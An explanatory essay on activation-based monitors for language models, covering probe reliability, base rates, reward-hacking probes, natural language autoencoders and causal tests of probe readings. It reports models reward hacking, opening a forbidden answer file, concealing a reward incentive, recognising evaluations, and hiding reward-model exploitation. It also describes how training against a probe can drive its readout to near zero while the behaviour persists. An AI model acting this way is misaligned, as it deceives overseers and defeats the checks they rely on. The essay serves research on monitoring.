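Once a developer releases a model, its weights usually stay fixed, and a monitor has to assess each input separately. For example, it might check whether the model is about to help with an attack or cheat on a task. Most such monitors read activations, which the model computes anyway, so they add little computation. In Qwen3.6-27B, the activations at one layer and one token are 5,120 numbers. A linear probe needs one multiplication for each number, whereas the model needs roughly 27 billion to process the token.

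Monitors seldom use gradients while a model is writing an answer. Computing a gradient means working backwards through the network after the forward pass, which takes more compute than the forward pass. It also requires a quantity to differentiate. In training, this is the loss on the actual next token, but during writing there is no such token to compare the prediction with. Gradients are more useful in later investigations, when the answer already exists.

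The experiments on gradients during training are therefore not direct evidence about activation monitors. A probe may detect a behaviour reliably even if the network's gradients are a poor guide to which components the behaviour needs. But the signal a probe reads, like a gradient, can accompany a behaviour in every test without helping to produce it.

### When an association is enough

A monitor can be useful even if its signal doesn't cause the behaviour it predicts, just as a barometer can help a sailor decide whether to leave harbour although moving its needle wouldn't prevent a storm. To stop harmful answers, a developer needs a signal that is usually high when an answer is harmful and low when it isn't. Booth, in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*, reports that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, already uses probes to flag potential trouble before an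 answer reaches the user.

A barometer helps predict the weather only while changes in its reading are linked to changes in the weather. If someone carries it up a mountain, the reading falls because air pressure falls with altitude, whether or not a storm is coming. Similarly, the link between a monitor's reading and the model's behaviour can break when the model, its inputs or its training change.

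Suppose a hidden state in a model causes a bad behaviour and also raises a signal that a monitor reads. The signal has no effect on the behaviour. The state and the behaviour occur together in 100 of every 1,000 cases, and the signal matches the state 95% of the time. The signal is therefore high in 95 of the 100 bad cases and in 45 of the 900 good ones. The monitor raises 140 alarms, and 68% of them are correct.

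A developer then fine-tunes the model for an unrelated purpose. This weakens the connection between the state and the signal, so that they match only 60% of the time. The state still causes the behaviour in the same 100 cases, so tests of the model's behaviour would show no change. But the signal is now high in 60 bad cases and 360 good ones, so only 14% of the alarms are correct.

In general, if a share b of cases is bad and the signal matches the state with probability m,

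share of alarms that are correct = b × m ÷ (b × m + (1 − b) × (1 − m))

In this example the developer might notice the problem, because the number of alarms has tripled from 140 to 420. A failure would be harder to notice if fine-tuning lowered the signal only in bad cases. The monitor would then detect 60 bad cases and still raise 45 false alarms, so the total would fall from 140 to 105. The developer might conclude that the model had become safer, although the monitor would miss 40 bad cases instead of 5.

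The formula also shows why rare behaviour is hard to monitor. If only one case in 1,000 is bad, less than 2% of the alarms are correct, even when the signal matches 95% of the time. Developers can send each alarm to a slower check that uses more computation, such as a language model that reads the whole conversation. In the original example, a second check that is also right 95% of the time would raise the share of correct alarms from 68% to 98%, while catching 90 of the 100 bad cases. This assumes the two checks make unrelated mistakes. If both react to the same misleading words, the second adds much less.

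A monitor that read the hidden state would have kept working after the fine-tuning, because that state still caused the behaviour. This is the main practical reason to prefer structural signals. But a model can also acquire a second way to produce the behaviour, and the monitor would miss those cases. A causal link makes the association between a signal and a behaviour more likely to last, but developers still need to retest a monitor whenever they change the model. Nghiem and colleagues' trait-space monitor, for instance, needed recalibrating for a larger model.

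### High accuracy from the wrong cue

A monitor can fail on new inputs even if the model stays the same. Researchers found signs of this in the training checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B, an open language model. For each of seven kinds of harmful request, they subtracted the average activations on harmless requests from those on harmful ones to get a direction, then scored new requests by how far their activations lay along it. They measured success as the probability that a harmful request scores higher than a harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5.

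On new requests from the same datasets, the directions did very well even at the start of training, when the model could not yet have learned anything about harm. Different words produce different activations even in a network with random weights. For example, if a drug's name appears only in the harmful requests, a direction can separate the two groups by detecting that name.

The researchers then had a language model rewrite the test requests with different vocabulary. For some kinds of harm, scores at early checkpoints fell from about 0.9 to between 0.6 and 0.8. For violence and privacy, they stayed near the maximum even with random weights, so some other superficial cue must have remained. In a stricter test, the harmless requests had the same structure as the harmful ones but different content. Scores were close to chance for the untrained model and tended to rise during training, as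 they should if the model was learning about harm. When the harmless requests also differed in phrasing and sentence structure, scores at early checkpoints were high again.

A probe's accuracy on data similar to its training data can't show whether it detects harm or vocabulary. Repeating the test on an untrained copy of the network is an easy way to find out, because a high score there can't come from anything the model has learned.

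Although the directions had all looked accurate on familiar data, they also differed greatly in their effects on behaviour. The researchers added directions from six checkpoints to the activations of the finished chat model, which normally refused about 31% of a mixed set of harmful and harmless requests. Directions from the earliest checkpoints tended to make its answers incoherent and didn't control refusals reliably, even after rescaling. Those from about step 100,000 onwards changed the refusal rate more predictably. Pushing towards harmfulness raised the rate to nearly 100% in some tests, but pushing the other way lowered it only slightly.

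### Probes for reward hacking

Some recent monitors look for reward hacking, in which a model earns the reward for a task without doing what its developers wanted, for example by finding the answer key. In *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), the interpretability company Goodfire describes probes it built to detect this. Goodfire reports that it examined three open models (Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max) on three benchmarks of tasks with many steps, and found reward hacking in 50–96% of runs.

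Those rates may partly reflect a broad definition. Goodfire's examples include copying a remembered solution when the instructions require the model to solve the problem itself, but also reasoning about hidden tests and recognising an evaluation. The high rates may also make a monitor look much better on these benchmarks than it would in ordinary use. If half of all runs involve hacking, a signal that correctly classifies 95% of hacking runs and 95% of other runs gives correct alarms 95% of the time, but this falls to 16% if only 1% of runs involve hacking.

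Goodfire found the signal by comparing average activations on simple, artificial coding examples. To check what it represents, the company looked for the internet passages that activated it most strongly. One is about manufacturers who design computers to run fast only during speed tests, and another is about an image-conversion system that used a nearly invisible pattern to hide information it would need later. Neither resembles a coding exercise, so the signal seems to respond to a general idea of gaming a measure.

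But a model that processes these passages is not cheating, so the signal might also be high when a user asks for an essay about cheating in speed tests. To measure such false alarms, a developer would need harmless test cases that discuss reward hacking, as well as ordinary ones. The passages also show what activates the signal, but not whether it helps produce the hacking.

Goodfire reports that its probes catch hacking that monitors of the model's written reasoning miss, and that they generalize well beyond their training data. It suggests using them to pause runs during hacking and to identify faulty training tasks that encourage it. For both uses, it is enough that the probes' readings are associated with hacking. When a probe flags a task as faulty, a person can inspect the task directly, and a false alarm wastes only some time.

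Goodfire has also used probes to change how models learn, which is more demanding. In an experiment that Booth describes, models received maths puzzles, a file containing the answers and an instruction not to open it. Ordinary training, which rewarded correct answers, taught the models to open the file almost every time. Goodfire says that using a probe to penalise cheating during training sharply reduces it. So far the company has tested this method only on models about 1/300th the size of the largest current ones.

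A model trained with a penalty on a probe's signal can reduce the penalty by cheating less, or by cheating with activations that the probe doesn't recognise. Zhou and Tao (2026) show in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* that a monitor's reading can be close to zero after training while the unwanted behaviour persists. In the worked example, fine-tuning weakened the signal by accident, but a penalty on the signal directly rewards weakening it.

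### Turning activations into text

A probe can detect only the property its builder chose in advance. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduces a tool that turns activations into ordinary text, so that researchers can look for things they hadn't thought to test. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues built it by training two modified copies of the model under study (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026). The describing copy receives the activations at one token and writes a description of fewer than 500 tokens. The reconstructing copy tries to reconstruct the activations from the description alone. The describing copy gets a larger reward the closer the reconstruction is to the original activations.

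They score the reconstruction as

1 − average squared error ÷ average squared error from always guessing the mean activations

The score is 0 if the reconstruction from the description is no better than guessing the mean, and 1 if it is perfect. If guessing the mean gives an error of 10 and the reconstruction gives an error of 3, the score is 0.7. The finished tools scored between 0.6 and 0.8, so the descriptions leave out a substantial part of the variation.

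A good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that the text is true or even readable, because the two copies could develop a private code. To prevent this, the team first trained them on summaries written by another Claude model. The team later tested for a code by reordering the points in the descriptions, paraphrasing them or translating them into French. These changes lowered the reconstruction score only slightly, so most of the information seems to come from the ordinary meaning of the words.

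The descriptions often contain false claims, and further training didn't make these less frequent. For example, one description of a text about Korean historical records named a source that the text never mentioned. Claims about broad themes were more reliable than claims about details, and a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at neighbouring tokens. Researchers can check these claims against the text that the model was processing. They can't check claims about the model's plans this way, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used interventions.

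In one intervention, Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description of its activations at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. The team replaced the rabbit and its rhymes with a mouse and rhymes for "mouse", reconstructed activations from both versions of the description, and added the difference between the reconstructions to the model's activations. The new rhyme appeared about half the time, sometimes in odd sentences. Because the edited description contained the word "mouse", the intervention may have made that word more likely without changing any plan.

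Another experiment avoided this problem. The user asked for an odd number, but a formula in the model's instructions rewarded even ones. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The team changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and added the resulting difference to the activations at a single token. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did after a random change. The edit contained no new number for the model to copy, so the information about the reward probably influenced its choice. By the definitions used here, the part of the description about the reward is a structural signal.

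A description can also correctly flag a problem but suggest the wrong explanation for it. In one test, researchers rigged Opus 4.6's calculator to return 492 for a calculation whose answer was 491. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. The descriptions referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer, which suggests that the model had not planned to deceive anyone. The team then used gradients to estimate how internal features affected the answer. The model had worked out 491 before it used the calculator, and its final answer drew more strongly on that result than on the calculator's output.

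Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also looked for signs that the model represents a situation as a test, even if it doesn't write so. They took descriptions at 50 random tokens of each response and had a language model check whether any referred to an evaluation. Its decisions agreed with human labels on 97% of 186 descriptions. In 10 of 16 evaluations, this method flagged more than 5% of the responses. In seven of those 10, the model never wrote that it was being tested.

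Nobody can observe directly whether the model represents a situation as a test, so the team changed conditions that should affect this and checked whether the measure responded:

- The measure was usually higher on evaluations than in ordinary use. It flagged only 2 of 50 internal coding conversations, and both were about designing evaluations. These seem to be false alarms caused by the topic, the same risk that Goodfire's signal faces.
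- Adding a direction associated with being tested raised the measure on all six evaluations in one experiment, and subtracting it lowered the measure on all six.
- Rewriting the prompts to seem more realistic lowered the measure or left it unchanged on all eleven evaluations, although several differences were small enough to be chance.

The results support using the measure to compare situations, but not to estimate how often a model represents a situation as a test. One reason is that a single description is enough to flag a whole response. If each description had an independent 0.1% chance of being a false alarm, the measure would wrongly flag about 5% of responses, and with a 1% chance it would wrongly flag about 40%. The percentage of responses flagged therefore depends heavily on how many tokens researchers sample.

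The method can also miss clear cases. In an evaluation that gave the model an opportunity for blackmail, the measure flagged fewer responses than a simple check of what the model wrote. The 50 random tokens often fell outside the short passage about being tested, and descriptions at neighbouring tokens didn't mention testing.

The choice of layer matters too. The team applied the tool to a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit the biases of a reward model (the system that scores answers during training) and to hide that it was doing so. AI agents using the tool could identify the cause of the misbehaviour without access to the training data. But the descriptions mentioned reward models only when the activations came from a layer just before the middle of the network. Descriptions of activations from two-thirds of the way through mentioned particular biases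 but not their common cause. Because the describing copy started out with the misbehaving model's weights, some of the useful information may also have come from its own weights rather than the activations it was describing.

### Similar readings with different effects

In *Gathered, Not Admitted*, Mazaheri (2026) tested whether two components in Qwen3.6-27B that change a monitor's reading by the same amount also matter equally for the behaviour. Each prompt contained a table that paired four languages with symbols, followed by a passage in one of those languages. In the main task, the model had to give the symbol for the passage's language, which required it to identify the language first.

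Mazaheri read the activations with a method from Gurnee and colleagues (2026), who studied which internal concepts a model can report on. The method multiplies a layer's activations by the average rate at which the final layer's activations change with them, then ranks every word in the vocabulary. If "Swedish" ranks near the top, Swedish is easy to read from that layer. Researchers use gradients to calculate the average rate, but a monitor could then apply the method without computing any more gradients.

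A monitor can read information from a model's activations that the model doesn't need for its task. A single linear probe identified the language, out of 20, in 80.8% of cases when the prompt asked for the language, and in 57.5% when it asked only whether the passage contained a question mark. The same kind of probe trained on shuffled labels reached at most 9%. Mazaheri replaced the activations at layer 39 with their average for the same type of question. The model's accuracy at naming the language fell from 98% to 38%, but its accuracy on the question-mark task didn't fall. A monitor for the language would have responded in both tasks, although only the naming task depended on that information.

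Mazaheri also swapped the internal concept. Suppose the passage is Japanese, and the table pairs Japanese with K and Swedish with V. The experiment replaces the activations at the last few tokens with those from a run on a Swedish passage. If the swap carries over the language, the model should look up Swedish in the original prompt's table and answer V. It can't copy V from the Swedish run, because that prompt uses other symbols. In layers 39 to 45, the model chose the predicted symbol 23 to 40 percentage points more often than the average of the other wrong symbols.

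Part of this effect passed through the direction that the lens reads. Removing that direction from the activations at layer 39 or 42 made the swap produce the predicted answer 19–46% less often, while removing an equally large component in a random direction made almost no difference. The reading is therefore partly structural in this task, but at least half of the effect passed through other information in the activations.

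To compare readings with effects, Mazaheri swapped the whole residual stream at layer 39, only that layer's attention output, or only a single head's part of that output. The swaps raised the new language's reading by 1.83, 1.68 and 1.63, which are within about 12% of one another, but their effects on the answer differed by a factor of 7.4. Swapping the whole stream raised the predicted symbol's margin over other wrong symbols by 2.56, compared with 0.44 for the attention output and 0.35 for the single head. It changed the answer to the predicted symbol in 29 of 80 cases, while the attention swap did so in one and the single-head swap in none.

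The readings are on a logarithmic scale, so the underlying difference is somewhat larger than 12%. An increase of 1.83 means the language's rank improved by a factor of about 68, while an increase of 1.63 means a factor of about 43. This difference is still much too small to explain the effects on the answer.

However, the three swaps are not independent, because the residual stream includes the attention output, which includes the head's contribution. Swapping the whole stream replaces everything the smaller swaps replace and much else. The result is best understood as evidence that the reading misses information the answer depends on. Within each kind of swap, the change in the reading correlated only weakly with the change in the answer (0.08 to 0.27). Mazaheri made this comparison in one model and on one task, so the factor of 7.4 may not apply elsewhere.

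### What each use of a monitor demands

Raising an alarm requires the least evidence, because the signal doesn't have to cause the behaviour. A developer needs to know how often the monitor detects the behaviour and how often it raises a false alarm, measured on new cases from the setting where it will run. These should include harmless cases that share the topic and wording of harmful ones, since such cases exposed the weakness of the harmfulness directions. The developer also needs an estimate of how common the behaviour is, because this affects what share of alarms will be correct. If the alarm is meant to prevent the behaviour, only detections that come before the behaviour should count.

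To explain a behaviour, researchers have to intervene on the signal and compare the result with that of an equally large change elsewhere. For example, changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description altered the answer more than a random change did. Researchers should also measure how much of the effect the signal accounts for. In the language swap, the readable direction was part of the cause but explained less than half of the effect.

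A developer repairing a model needs evidence that the behaviour disappears and does not return through another mechanism. Subtracting a direction might suppress the behaviour on the tested inputs while the information survives in other directions, as it did when Jiang refitted probes. Training against the signal may also make the signal stop tracking the behaviour. The developer therefore has to test the behaviour itself, on inputs not used in the repair, and check that the model keeps its other abilities. For instance, if the developer uses a probe to penalise a model for opening an answer file, records of which files the model opened are better evidence than the probe's score.

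Certifying that a behaviour is absent is the most demanding use of a monitor, because the absence of alarms is evidence only to the extent that the monitor would have detected the behaviour. If a monitor that detects every bad case raises no alarms on 3,000 representative inputs, the developer can be about 95% confident that the behaviour occurs in fewer than one case in 1,000. If the monitor detects only 60% of bad cases, that limit rises to about one in 600. The developer can't calculate any limit without knowing the monitor's current detection rate, and a rate measured before the model's last round of training may no longer apply.
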